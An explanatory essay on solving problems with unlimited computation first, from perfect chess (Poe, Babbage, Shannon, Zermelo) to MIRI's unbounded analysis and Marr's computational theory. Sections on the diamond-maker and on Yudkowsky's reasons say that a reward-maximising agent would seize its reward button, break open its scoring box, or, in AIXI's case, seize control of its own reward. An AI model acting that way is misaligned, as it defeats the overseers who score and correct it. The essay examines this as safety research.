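# Solving a problem with unlimited computation before looking for a practical algorithm

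## What an unbounded solution is: perfect chess before any chess program

An unbounded solution is a fully specified procedure that would solve a problem if computing time and memory were unlimited. A bounded solution solves the problem, perhaps imperfectly, on a machine that people can build. Many problems had an unbounded solution long before they had a bounded one, and some researchers, particularly in artificial intelligence (AI) safety, recommend working in that order. They argue that anyone looking for a practical algorithm should first ask how to solve the problem with unlimited computation, because a person who cannot answer does not yet understand what the algorithm has to do. Other researchers reply that limits on time and memory are part of the problem and belong in the theory from the start. Still others would rather build working systems and learn from how they fail.

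Chess is the standard example. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the American mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) described a procedure for playing perfectly and showed that no machine could carry it out. He chose chess because its rules sharply define both the allowed moves and the goal, and he hoped that a solution would help with more significant problems, such as translation and logical deduction. In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without playing perfectly.

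A description is fully specified, or an "effective specification", when someone could write it out as a program without leaving any term undefined. "Play the strongest move" fails this test because "strongest" is undefined. For much of the nineteenth century, it was an open question whether chess had an effective specification, and at least one able writer thought he could prove that it had none.

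### Poe and Babbage on chess-playing machines

In 1769 Baron Kempelen, a Hungarian nobleman, built a chess-playing automaton, a figure in Turkish dress seated at a large box full of wheels and levers. Its later owner, Maelzel, toured the United States with it, and Edgar Allan Poe went to see it repeatedly. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player*, published in the Southern Literary Messenger in April 1836 and reprinted in *The Works of Edgar Allan Poe, Volume 4*, Poe correctly concluded that a man was hidden in the box. Most of the essay examines the order in which Maelzel opened the doors and the places where a body could fit. But Poe first argues from the nature of chess alone that a mind must direct the automaton, and he believed this could be proved mathematically.

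Poe's argument starts from Charles Babbage's calculating machine, which he admired. In arithmetic and algebra, the data determine the first step and each step determines the next until the result, so a train of gears can follow the same sequence. In chess, no move is determined by the one before it. Spectators of the same game would advise different moves, and the uncertainty grows as play goes on. Poe adds that even if the automaton's own moves did follow a fixed sequence, the opponent's choices would disrupt it.

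Poe was right that each chess position branches into many continuations, but the conclusion he drew from this does not follow. A player's choice in each position can be fixed even though the course of the game is open. A rule that assigns one move to every position is fully determinate, and the opponent's choice only supplies a new position to look up, much as a user enters a new number into a calculating machine.

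A further argument in the essay turns on the fact that the automaton had occasionally lost. A pure machine, Poe holds, would always win. Once an inventor has found the principle by which a machine can play chess, an extension of the same principle would let it win a game, a further extension would let it win every game, and no inventor would stop halfway. Shannon singled out this assumption as a clear non sequitur: Poe had supposed that a machine which invariably wins is as easy to design as one which wins occasionally. About machines that people can build, Shannon is plainly right. But Poe had limited his claim to the difficulty "as regards the principle of the operations necessary", and as a remark about principle it comes close to the truth. A procedure that looks a few moves ahead becomes a perfect one if it looks ahead to the end of every possible game, and the extension calls for no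 new idea. It calls for time, in quantities that separate an unbounded solution from a bounded one. (Even a perfect machine would not always win. If best play by both sides leads to a draw, it can only draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes.)

In *The Author's Further Contributions to Human Knowledge*, a chapter of his memoirs, Babbage (1864) recalls asking people of every class and age whether games of skill require human reason. Almost all thought so. A few with mathematical training accepted that a machine might play such games, but denied that anyone could design one, because even the simplest games include "myriads of combinations".

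Babbage writes that he soon demonstrated that an automaton can play every game of skill. If the automaton can choose the right move in any position, it can also choose the right move in the new position after the opponent replies. It will therefore win whenever the starting position allows a win, and playing a whole game reduces to finding the best move in one arbitrary position. This meets Poe's worry about the opponent's will, since the machine can answer any reply without predicting which one the opponent will choose.

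For the single position, Babbage lists what the automaton must settle, in order. Is the position possible under the rules? Has the automaton already lost, or already won? Can it win at the next move? If not, could the opponent win if he had the move, and can the automaton prevent this? Can it make a move that would leave it, given a further move, with two different ways of winning? If all of these fail, it must look forward three or more moves. Most of these steps are concrete enough to give to a mechanic. The last covers nearly all of chess, but Babbage does not describe how the automaton should look ahead or combine what it finds, so his demonstration falls just short of an effective specification.

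He considered the matter settled on other grounds. His planned Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never completed, had mechanisms that he regarded as equivalent to memory and foresight. He therefore thought the whole question depended on whether the machine could represent all the combinations of the game. Allowing a hundred moves on each side for the longest game of chess, he found that the engine's combinations "enormously surpassed" the number required. He does not show the calculation, but he could easily have reached this answer from the size of the engine's store. In another chapter of the memoirs, *Of the Analytical Engine*, Babbage describes a store of a thousand columns, each holding a number of up to fifty digits. Such a store has 10^50,000 possible states. Two hundred turns with thirty choices at each (a typical figure for chess) make about 10^295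 games, so the engine could hold the record of any one of them with ample room to spare.

The engine could hold any one of 10^295 games, but Babbage never calculated how long it would take to go through them all. The omission is curious, because he thought hard about speed elsewhere. He expected the engine to complete sixty additions a minute, and he predicted that whenever people used it to get a result, they would ask which course of calculation was fastest. He also explained that he had kept a finite machine unlimited in power by substituting unlimited time for unlimited space. His chess automaton relies on the same substitution. If the engine could go through one complete game per second, the rate he expected for additions, 10^295 games would take about 3 × 10^287 years.

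Babbage went further with tit-tat-to (tic-tac-toe). He counted the possible situations, found the number comparatively insignificant, and sketched a mechanism. The sketch exposed a difficulty that his general demonstration had not addressed. The instruction to make the best move does not determine a move when two are equally good, and a machine with no provision for ties would attempt both motions at once. He therefore had the machine count the games it had won and take one move if the count was even and the other if it was odd. With three equal moves, it would divide the count by three and choose according to the remainder.

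### Perfect chess as a procedure

Shannon spells out what Babbage put only in a phrase. He first defines a position to include everything about the game so far that affects the rest of it: where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, what the last move was (which decides whether a capture en passant is legal), and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move (fifty without either bring a draw). For simplicity he ignores the rule about repeated positions. Once the players have chosen colours, chess involves no chance and neither player has hidden information, so every position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win however Black defends, Black can force a win however White defends, or each side can force at least a draw.

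To find out which class a position belongs to, and which move to play, one considers every legal move, every reply to each of those moves, and so on to the end of every possible game. The fifty-move rule guarantees that each line does end; Shannon gives 6,350 moves as the length of the longest game. One then works backward. Let +1 stand for a win by White, 0 for a draw and −1 for a win by Black. The value V(P) of a position P is:

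- the result of the game, if the game is over at P;
- the largest value among the positions that White can move to, if it is White's turn;
- the smallest value among the positions that Black can move to, if it is Black's turn.

This is minimax search, which chooses a move by working back from the end of the search, assuming that each side always picks its best continuation. In a toy example, White opens with move A or B, Black chooses between two replies to either, and White then chooses between two closing moves, which end the game.

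| White's opening move | Black's reply | Results of White's two closing moves | Value with White's best closing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | loss, win | +1 |
| A | second | draw, loss | 0 |
| B | first | win, win | +1 |
| B | second | loss, loss | −1 |

The calculation starts in the right-hand column, where White picks the better of the two closing moves. One step back, Black picks the reply that leaves White with the lower value, which is 0 after A and −1 after B. White therefore plays A first, and the game is a draw with best play. Two of the four endings after B are wins for White, against only one of the four after A, so a player who counted winning endings would choose B and lose. Shannon's own example gives White three moves and Black three replies to each, with estimates instead of final results at the nine end points. Black's best replies leave White's moves worth +1, −7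 and −6, so White takes the move worth +1.

These three rules form an effective specification because the rules of chess define every term in them. Shannon outlined programs that apply the rules of chess. They represent each of the 64 squares with a whole number from −6 to +6, which shows what stands on it. One program makes a given move, six others each list the moves available to one kind of piece, and another assembles the list of legal moves, removing any that would leave the king in check. These programs alone can play legal chess by picking moves at random, but so badly that Shannon usually gave checkmate in four or five moves. They would play perfectly if they also searched to the end of the game with minimax.

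The obstacle is the amount of computation. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side creates roughly 10^3 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves, which gives (10^3)^40 = 10^120 variations. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one variation per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to calculate its first move. This is true but far too low. 10^120 microseconds are 10^114 seconds, and a year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the calculation would take about 3 × 10^106 years. As Shannon knew, 10^120 is also low, because games between people typically end when one player resigns, while the machine would have to continue to checkmate or a draw. Even with only ten choices per turn, a game of 6,350 moves by each side would have 10^12,700 variations.

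He also considered a dictionary that listed every possible position with the correct move beside it. He estimated that it would have 64!/(32!(8!)²(2!)⁶) entries, or roughly 10^43. The formula counts the ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares, without counting an arrangement again when identical items are swapped. These items are the 32 empty squares, the eight pawns on each side, and the six pairs of rooks, knights and bishops. The formula omits positions in which captures have occurred and includes many that no legal game could reach, so it is only a rough guide to scale. By these figures, the tree has 10^77 times as many variations as the dictionary has entries, because enormous numbers of different games pass through the same position.

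The tree search and the dictionary are both unbounded solutions to the same problem. The tree search would take far too long, but it needs very little memory, because a program that follows one line of play to its end, backs up and tries the next has to remember only the current line. Shannon allowed about 270 bits for a position and 360 for a list of moves, and at that rate even the longest possible game fits into about one megabyte. The dictionary, once filled in, would give its answers quickly, but no one could build a memory large enough to hold it.

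Some games can be played perfectly without searching the whole tree. In Nim, where players take turns removing matches from piles, a player can write the number in each pile in binary, one beneath another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose if the opponent plays correctly. Piles of 3, 5 and 6 matches (011, 101 and 110) form such a position. This rule gives the same result as a full search with only a little arithmetic, and Westinghouse exhibited a machine, the Nimotron, that played the game perfectly. Before that, in 1914, Torres y Quevedo had built a device that followed explicit rules to force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. Both are bounded solutions, but Shannon doubted that anyone would find a simple and exact rule for the whole of chess, whose rules are so arbitrary and complicated.

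Shannon called perfect play "quite impractical" and merely legal play trivial. He spent the rest of the paper on a third aim, a skilful game perhaps comparable to that of a good human player. He proposed searching only a few moves ahead and then applying an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is without playing it out.

### Proving that a strategy exists and finding it

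Shannon remarked that the division of positions into three classes is, for practical purposes, an existence theorem. It guarantees that every position belongs to one of the classes but gives no practical way to find out which. He cited John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games* (1944) for the result, but the idea is older. Textbooks usually credit the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo for his 1913 paper, which Schwalbe and Walker translated into English in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997). Zermelo asked whether one can define the value of an arbitrary position objectively, without psychological notions such as the "perfect player". He said he was not dealing with any method of practical play.

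His definition uses sets of possible games. White can force a win from a given position within r moves if and only if there is a non-empty set of continuations that all end in a win for White within r moves and that cover all of Black's options. This second condition means that wherever Black could have moved differently in one continuation, the set also contains a continuation that is identical up to that point and then includes the different move. White therefore has a reply to anything Black does. If White can't force a win, the position is drawn when a similar set exists in which White never loses, and lost when no such set exists.

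Zermelo was more interested in how long a win takes, and argued that it never takes more moves than the game has positions. Dénes König found a gap in that argument in 1927, and Zermelo supplied a new proof in an appendix to König's paper. Shortly afterwards, László Kalmár gave the clear statement of the three classes that is now credited to Zermelo. Schwalbe and Walker found no step in Zermelo's paper that works backward from the end of the game, though many authors write that he used this method. To their knowledge, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the first proof that does. If they are right, about thirty years passed between an exact definition of a won position and a published proof whose steps can also be used to compute which positions are won.

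Shannon gives an example where a short proof shows that a player can avoid losing but not which moves to play. If the rules of chess allowed a player to pass, White could secure at least a draw from the starting position. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. Otherwise White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image. Since White had no winning move in it, neither does Black, so Black can do no better than draw.

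This proof does not show what White should do on the first move. If White has a winning first move, passing gives Black the mirror image of that move, and White loses against correct play. Passing is therefore sound only if White has no winning first move, which the proof does not settle. The only general way to find out is to search the tree.

Mathematicians call this kind of reasoning strategy-stealing. In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman (2019) asked whether such proofs fail to identify the winning move because the proofs are weak or because finding the move is hard. One of their examples is Chomp, in which two players take turns eating a chocolate bar whose top right square is poisoned. On each turn, a player eats a chosen square and everything remaining below it and to its left, and whoever eats the poison loses. The first player has a winning strategy. If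 the first player eats only the bottom left square, either that move wins or the second player has a winning reply. But any reply would also have removed the bottom left square if played first, so the first player could have opened with it and left the same position. The argument again proves that a winning move exists without identifying it.

They also describe a general construction that closely resembles Shannon's pass. In any two-player game that cannot end in a draw, the first player begins by choosing which side to play. The first player can then always win, but choosing the right side is exactly as hard as working out who wins the original game. Since this trick would make almost any game hard, Bodwin and Grossman concentrated on two more natural classes of game, one generalising Chomp and the other generalising Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board.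 For both classes they proved that finding a good first move is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. For the Hex-like games, the result holds even when draws are impossible, so that the first player is certain to have a winning move.

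These theorems concern families of games of growing size, so they do not establish how hard a particular game is on a particular board. Some games in these families are easy. In one that Bodwin and Grossman discuss, symmetry makes every opening move equally good. With unlimited computing, the difficulty disappears for all finite games because exhaustive search will always find the move that the proof guarantees, but this argument does not extend to infinite games.

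### What "unlimited" can mean

People use the phrase "unlimited computing" for requirements of very different strength. Solving ordinary chess requires only the mildest kind, a computation that is finite but too large to carry out physically. The search ends with the right answer after a definite number of steps, so an ordinary computer that never wore out would eventually finish it.

Chess can also be imagined on an infinite board, with only finitely many moves for each piece in any position and no rules that force a draw. Schwalbe and Walker mention chess on an infinite board as an example of the games that König studied. König proved that if a player can force a win from a given starting position in such a game, there is a fixed number of moves within which the player can do so. A program can therefore search one move deep, then two, then three, and report "no forced win" until it finds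 one. If a forced win exists, the program will eventually find it and stop. If none exists, the report is correct from the start, but the program runs for ever without confirming it. Computer scientists call such an answer computable in the limit, meaning that the program's successive guesses eventually become correct and stay correct, though in general an observer cannot tell when this has happened.

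Some infinite games cannot be solved by any program. Their rules can make the moves imitate the steps of an arbitrary computer program, so that deciding whether a player can force a win means deciding whether that program ever halts. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no Turing machine, his abstract model of a computer with unlimited memory, can decide this correctly for every program. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter programs, is computable only in the limit, meaning that its calculated probabilities approach the right values as the computation continues, but the user never learns how close they are.

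Kalmár allowed infinitely many moves from a single position. A player may then be certain to win although no fixed number of moves is sure to be enough, and Kalmár had to measure the length of a win in transfinite ordinals, numbers that continue the count beyond all the finite ones. To establish that White wins such a game, one may have to check infinitely many replies by Black, each with infinitely many continuations of its own. For games of this sort in general, no Turing machine reaches the right answer, even by way of guesses that eventually settle. The task needs a hypercomputer in the strict sense, an imaginary machine that finishes computations no Turing machine could. (In looser usage the word covers any imaginary machine that finishes what no real computer could, perfect chess included.)

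Unlimited computing power leaves the problem itself the same, but theorists often also assume an unrealistic setup, which changes it. For example, the agent may know all the rules that govern its environment, the environment may wait while the agent computes, or nothing in the environment may be able to damage the agent. Chess as Shannon defined it has all of these features. Both players see the whole board, unlike in Kriegspiel, a variant he mentions for contrast. There is no clock, and no sequence of moves can damage the machine.

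Maelzel's exhibitions were less orderly. According to Poe, if an opponent made a move, waited for the slight shoulder motion that always preceded the automaton's reply, and then took the move back, the automaton's arm would stay still. If an opponent made an illegal move, the automaton rapped on the box, shook its head, put the piece back and took the next turn. Maelzel usually limited play to half an hour. The man in the box could cope with all of this, but minimax search over chess positions does not account for any of it, and a faster computer would not change that.

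Either kind of idealisation can occur without the other. Deep Blue ran on IBM hardware with limited computing power, but its problem was still confined to 64 squares and a fixed set of rules. A theorist can instead assume that an agent has unlimited computing power, and ask how it should act in a world where some actions would destroy the computer it runs on.

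## The case for solving the problem with unlimited computation first

Nate Soares argued that the builders of practical chess machines needed Shannon's unbounded solution to chess, and that researchers with a different problem should begin by looking for its equivalent. He made the case in *MIRI's Approach* (2015), a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of future AI. Shannon's solution came long before Deep Blue, but that order of events does not establish either claim. Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the practice "unbounded analysis". They recommend it where researchers are still confused about what a solution would have to do. Yudkowsky grants that nobody needs to work out how to steer a robotic car with unlimited computing, since engineers already have programs that steer real ones.

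Neither of them numbers the steps of the argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on a computer with unlimited time and memory.
2. Therefore, anyone who has no unbounded solution has no bounded solution either.
3. A person who cannot say how to solve the problem with unlimited computing does not yet understand what work the program must do.
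4. Where mistakes could be disastrous, people need that understanding before they build the program.
5. The best way to get it is to look for an unbounded solution and leave speed and memory for later.

The opening premise is nearly trivial, because a larger machine can run the same program and leave its remaining capacity idle. Jacob Cannell, commenting on the post, suggested that extra computing might make a problem harder: an agent with more of it would look further ahead, where the possible futures multiply exponentially. Soares replied that one can always "just… not use it". That is a sufficient answer as long as only the person solving the problem gets the larger machine. (If an opponent gets one too, as when someone is trying to break a code, the problem itself changes.)

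The inference to the second step is valid, but it doesn't show whether to look for an unbounded solution or a practical program first. Any practical program is also an unbounded solution, so a researcher could find both at once by tinkering with a machine until it worked.

Understanding a problem and being able to solve it don't always go together. We know exactly what a solution to Turing's halting problem would have to do, yet no program can solve it. A trained neural network is a complete program that would run on any larger machine, but its makers may have little idea how it works. A solution that uses unlimited computation helps understanding when it is simple enough for a reader to see why it gives the right answer, as minimax search is. Unlimited computation doesn't guarantee a simple solution, but it makes one easier to write because the programmer needs no shortcuts.

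### Why understanding should come before building

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that certain theoretical insights must come first in safety-critical work, where mistakes can kill people, though they concede that application has preceded theory in many cases. They want an exact account of the problem a system is meant to solve, and an explanation of why that particular system should solve it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but work on the account can start now. They give the example of chess, where a programmer who could define checkmate but lacked the ideas of a game tree and of backtracking through it would find it hard to justify confidence in any rule of thumb for choosing moves.

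Soares argues that tests alone cannot establish that a powerful search process is safe, and that its designers must also know how it works. His example is a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, rather than using the capacitors that a human designer would have used. If Bird and Layzell had tested their search only in a simulation containing the features they thought relevant, they would never have noticed that it could produce such a circuit.

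The example is good evidence against relying on simulated tests. It is weaker evidence for working at a whiteboard, because Bird and Layzell discovered the trick by running a physical machine. A theorist writing down an ideal model of the circuit could easily have left out radio waves for the same reason that a programmer writing a simulation would.

Soares and Fallenstein also argue that theory would help people delegate research to machines. Someone who understands ideal Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, could ask a highly capable system for better and better approximations to it. Without any probability theory, they could ask only for good ways to revise their confidence in a claim, and would have no assurance that this was the right question. The argument requires only that people will delegate important technical work and will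 need to state exactly what they want, so it does not depend on whether theory came first in the past.

The historical evidence is harder to weigh. Soares points out that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out the theory of computation before electronic computers existed, and that Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability formal foundations after centuries of reasoning that had led to paradoxes. People who build computers and statistical programs still use these results. But Soares chose these examples because they succeeded, and he does not count the attempts at foundations that failed. Turing and Church also had no electronic computers to experiment on, so their success does not show whether experiment would have been faster. Yudkowsky himself allows that being confused about a problem does not prove that working at a whiteboard is the best way to solve it.

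### Asking "can I write the code yet?"

Yudkowsky tests for confusion by asking whether one could write the program yet if it could run on an impossibly large computer. He imagines a philosopher who holds that an ideal chess program should evaluate the ideal goodness of each move. The philosopher gives goodness a symbol and writes a very formal-looking paper about it. A programmer who tries to write the program can easily handle the parts that accept moves and display the board, and can use random numbers in place of goodness for a while. But the programmer can't write the module that calculates goodness, because the paper never defined the term.

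The programmer gets stuck while writing the program, before running anything. Yudkowsky concludes that people who have learned to recognise this experience can have it sooner, by trying and failing to outline the program on a whiteboard. Writing the code for the display only delayed the point at which the programmer got stuck. Minimax search can be outlined in this way because it leaves no term undefined.

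Assuming unlimited computation makes the test stricter, since nobody can blame a missing definition on slow hardware. It also narrows down what is missing. If programmers can list the possible answers and write a check that recognises a correct one, they can solve the problem with unlimited computation by trying every answer, provided a correct one exists. Programmers who are still stuck must be unable to write the list or the check.

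This test finds undefined terms but not bad definitions. Someone could define the goodness of a move as the number of pieces the player has left afterwards, and the program would be complete but play terribly. On a real computer, a few games would reveal the error. An unbounded solution usually cannot be run, and Yudkowsky calls this the classic weakness of the method, because conceptual and factual mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed. He also accepts that writing small working programs can help when the problem has a natural representation in code. Poe might have agreed that gears could check whether a chess move was legal, and trying to build such a checker might have led him to the idea of search. Sometimes a sketch is enough, as it was for Babbage with tied moves in tic-tac-toe.

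### A diamond-making agent on a Jupiter-sized computer

Soares divides open AI problems into those that people can already solve in principle but not in practice, and those that nobody could yet solve even by brute force. In 2015 he put computer vision and language understanding in the first group. With enough computing power, a program could learn to answer questions about pictures or conversations from an indestructible box that displays them with the questions and scores the answers. The program could treat every Turing machine up to some size as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that conflict with the box's behaviour so far, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and choose the answers with the highest predicted score. This is a scaled-down version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of a reward-maximising agent.

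Soares stressed that this method was useless in practice and that language processing was far from having a practical solution. Neural networks have since become very good at both tasks. This fits his division, because he described deep learning as a tool for problems people already knew how to solve by brute force.

Soares illustrates the problems that nobody could solve even in principle with an example whose goal is deliberately simple. A programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories and laboratories, and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. It does not matter how the machine makes the diamond or what it takes apart to get the carbon. In outline, the program should build a model of the world, predict what would happen under each available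 plan, and carry out a plan that leads to a great deal of diamond.

The brute-force method for the box produces the wrong kind of world model for this problem, because each hypothesis is an opaque Turing machine. The program can run the machine and read off the sensory data it predicts, such as the next image from a camera, but it can't identify the objects the machine represents. This did no harm with the box, because the score was part of the predicted data. The amount of diamond in the universe isn't part of that data, so the program would have to look inside the hypothesis and work out which patterns in the Turing machine's memory correspond to carbon atoms. Two machines could predict exactly the same observations but store the world in entirely different ways, without labels for what their patterns represent.

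If programmers turned diamond-making back into a scoring problem, a program that selected plans only by their predicted score would prefer any plan that seized control of the score. For example, a supervisor might press a reward button whenever the machine did something useful. A program built to maximise the number of presses would then prefer plans that gave it control of the button. Soares had to make the box indestructible for the same reason, because otherwise the plan with the highest predicted score would very likely be to break it open and alter the scoring.

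The goal must also still apply when the machine improves its model of physics. A program that starts with a model made of atoms may later adopt one made of protons, neutrons and electrons, and then one made of quantum fields. It would need a way to recognise a covalent bond in each. Soares and Fallenstein call this the problem of ontology identification, an ontology being the set of basic things that a model treats as existing. More computing power does not help, because the goal lacks an effective specification. "The amount of diamond" is defined for arrangements of atoms but not for an arbitrary Turing machine, so a programmer who tried to write the function would get stuck, as the chess programmer did.

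One reader of Soares's post replied that the puzzle might arise only because it assumes unlimited computing. An agent like AIXI can derive every prediction from a single most detailed model, so its designers worry about what happens to the concept of a carbon atom when that model changes. A machine with limited resources would keep several models, switch between them to suit the task, and use the detailed ones only where the extra precision justified the extra computation. Its designers would instead have to make sure that the right configurations in the subatomic model matched the concept of a carbon atom in the coarser one. The reader expected ordinary machine-learning research to solve this problem on the way to general AI.

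Soares's remark about leaving computing power unused does not answer this objection, which is about where researchers direct their attention. Yet solving the reader's version of the problem still requires a rule for matching patterns in one model to concepts in another, and Soares had no such rule either. The example therefore identifies something nobody knew how to program, but it does not show that a theorist who assumes unlimited computation will find it sooner than an engineer working with a real computer.

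Unlimited computing is only one of the simplifications Soares considers. He generally advises asking what would remain unsolved if the challenge were far easier, and he mentions that others ask what would remain if they could reliably predict human behaviour. From these problems he selects those that look tractable, that ordinary AI research is unlikely to solve anyway, and that people could not safely leave to a machine.

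### Yudkowsky's reasons for postponing realism

Yudkowsky gives four reasons for assuming unlimited computation, and often an unrealistic setup too. Confusion is easier to clear up in a simple setting, exact proposals are easier to criticise, very capable agents may behave more like the ideal than like early approximations to it, and the programs researchers had were poor models of the agents that worried him.

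Shannon's ideal procedure for playing chess was far simpler than Deep Blue. Someone who doubted, as Poe did, that any machine could play chess would learn more from a page about game trees than from Deep Blue's code. Much of that code would concern speed, which was not the source of Poe's doubt.

His dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, published by MIRI, illustrates both this point and the one about criticism. It is set in a world with aeroplanes but no theory of orbits. Beth's institute wants to know how fast to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly spherical, airless Earth for ever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but thinks anyone who could plan a real route to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so she is alarmed that no one can solve it. She adds that including realistic detail at this stage would leave only "verbal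 fantasies". A designer with an enormous flowchart of gears and rudders can answer every objection with "my rocket won't do that", because the design is too vague for anyone to prove otherwise.

The dialogue is persuasive partly because its readers already know about gravity, so they can see that removing the atmosphere leaves the essential part of the problem intact. Researchers facing an open problem do not know which parts are essential, and Beth admits that the cannonball may turn out to be unimportant.

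If a complete definition is wrong, critics can demonstrate the error without hindsight, whatever the definition's practical value. In Yudkowsky's view, AIXI mattered to AI safety because its definition was complete. When critics pointed out that such an agent would try to seize control of its own reward, nobody could reply that the definition had meant something else.

He uses chess again to support his claim about very capable agents. Early programs had odd habits that an onlooker could trace to their algorithms, while modern ones mostly seem to make good moves. An analysis of the ideal might therefore describe advanced machines better than an analysis of today's programs would. This is plausible for chess, where every position has a correct value that programs can approach, but less obvious for tasks without an agreed ideal.

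Yudkowsky's remaining reason has weakened with time. He wrote that existing algorithms could not naturally represent an agent that reasons about changing its own code, and that this kind of problem was easier to express by assuming unlimited computation than by writing a small working program. Language models can now read, write and discuss the code of AI systems, so researchers can investigate at least some questions about such agents by experiment.

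### How an unbounded solution can miss the problem

Proponents have described two ways their own method goes wrong. Yudkowsky illustrates one with an agent that builds its own successor. The aim is to explain how an agent could use its present reasoning to approve a successor that is at least as capable and keeps the same goals. This seems easy with unlimited computation, because the agent can simulate the successor exactly, follow all the consequences of its actions, and build it if the results are good.

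This procedure leaves out what made the question hard. An agent must be larger than its successor to simulate it exactly, so each generation would have to be smaller than the one before. Soares and Fallenstein argue that if a parent agent could check what its successor would do in every situation, it would already know the successor's actions, and the successor would not be any smarter. They call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict agents more intelligent than themselves.

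Yudkowsky's remedy is to state exactly what is wrong with the easy answer and add a requirement that rules it out. Here, the agent must be able to approve a successor without knowing its exact actions. Researchers then tried agents that use unlimited time to search for a logical proof that a proposed successor is safe. These agents are also wildly unrealistic, but they face a difficulty that unlimited time does not remove. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on such a system therefore cannot prove that a successor using the same system will never prove a falsehood.

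Unlimited time does not remove this obstacle. Practical agents will have to reason with probabilities, so the obstacle might be an artefact of formal logic. Yudkowsky invites anyone who thinks so to show how probabilistic reasoning avoids it. Soares and Fallenstein report that many of the same obstacles reappear in early systems of probabilistic logic, and that work on simplified models has produced partial solutions.

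A theorist can also miss the problem by hiding it in an undefined term. AIXI assumes that nothing in the environment can affect the agent except through its senses. Without that assumption, the agent might take a drug that alters its thinking or drop an anvil on its head, and no one has fully defined how it should allow for this. A theorist might write that the agent maximises the expected value of its ordinary effects on the world, plus a residual term for the value of all effects that change its processing or destroy its hardware. The formula looks complete, but no one can compute the residual term, which contains the whole original problem.

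A theorist who tries to write the program will discover the residual term, because it has no definition. Writing the program won't reveal the fault in the exact simulator, because the simulator can be specified completely for an agent larger than its successor. The only warning sign Yudkowsky gives for that fault is that the paper was too easy to write and the original question seems no clearer afterwards. Researchers have to judge this for themselves, and people tend to be lenient about their own simplifications.

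In a forum discussion of MIRI's work, a critic argued that researchers who begin with a hypercomputer will mostly derive paradoxes, and cited the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who blamed many paradoxes on passing to an infinite limit too early. A defender answered with a further restriction, that an unbounded algorithm should be a limit of bounded ones, so that a very powerful ordinary computer could in principle approximate it as closely as anyone liked. The defender would allow Solomonoff induction and finding a proof of a statement if one exists, among other operations. A program can approximate the proof search by looking for proofs of up to a hundred steps, then up to a thousand, and so on.

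This restriction excludes some misleading idealisations. For example, two agents with unlimited computing might each seem able to simulate the other in full. On finite machines, at least one agent will be too small to simulate the other, however large the machines are, so mutual simulation is not the limit of anything that could be built. The restriction does not require that users can tell how close an approximation is to the ideal, or that the approximation improves at a useful rate.

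### Marr's computational theory

The neuroscientist David Marr had reached a similar view decades earlier, while studying vision. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divides solving an information-processing problem into developing a theory of what is being computed and why, and finding algorithms to compute it. Before devising the algorithms, he writes, one has to know exactly what they should do. Once researchers have the theory, they never have to work it out again. The Fourier transform, for example, which breaks a signal down into its component frequencies, has a single mathematical theory and several algorithms, some suited to a serial computer and others to an arrangement of lenses.

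Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, distinguished four levels of description. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, settled on three: the computational theory, the representation and algorithm, and the hardware. For a cash register, the computational theory states that the machine performs addition and explains why. Marr lists conditions that together determine this operation: buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor their division into piles should affect the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. The representation and algorithm level covers the choice of decimal or binary numbers and the procedure for carrying digits, and the hardware level covers the wheels or transistors. The choice of algorithm depends on the hardware as well as the theory, but the task alone determines the theory.

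Marr's account of early computer vision offers some evidence for his approach. Researchers invented and tried many operators for finding edges in images, but they could not prove which was best because no one had stated precisely what such an operator should achieve. Berthold Horn, by contrast, worked out how lighting, surface shape, reflectance and viewpoint together produce the brightness of each point in an image. He expressed the relation as a differential equation, which can be solved for the shape if the lighting and reflectance are known.

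The same history also shows the risk of unrealistic setups. Other researchers had restricted their programs to scenes of matte white blocks against a black background. They essentially solved the problem of interpreting line drawings of such scenes, but according to Marr, the solution did not generalise to ordinary scenes as they had hoped. Writing programs that ran on real computers had not kept them from choosing the wrong simplification.

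A computational theory differs somewhat from an unbounded solution. It justifies computing one thing rather than another, which a bare procedure does not, and it need not describe a procedure at all. In a footnote, Marr accepts that exhaustive search can in principle solve chess, the standard example of an unbounded solution, but says that the real interest lies in the pieces of computation that people apply to the game.

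He also doubted that every problem has a clean theory. Some may be solved only by many processes acting at once, with no description simpler than their interaction itself. He thought the most likely example was protein folding, in which many forces act on a long molecule and a different few are decisive at each moment. The most promising studies in 1977 simulated the whole process in detail. With enough computing power and accurate physics, such a simulation would be an unbounded solution, but it would not provide the compact understanding that Soares and Yudkowsky hope for.

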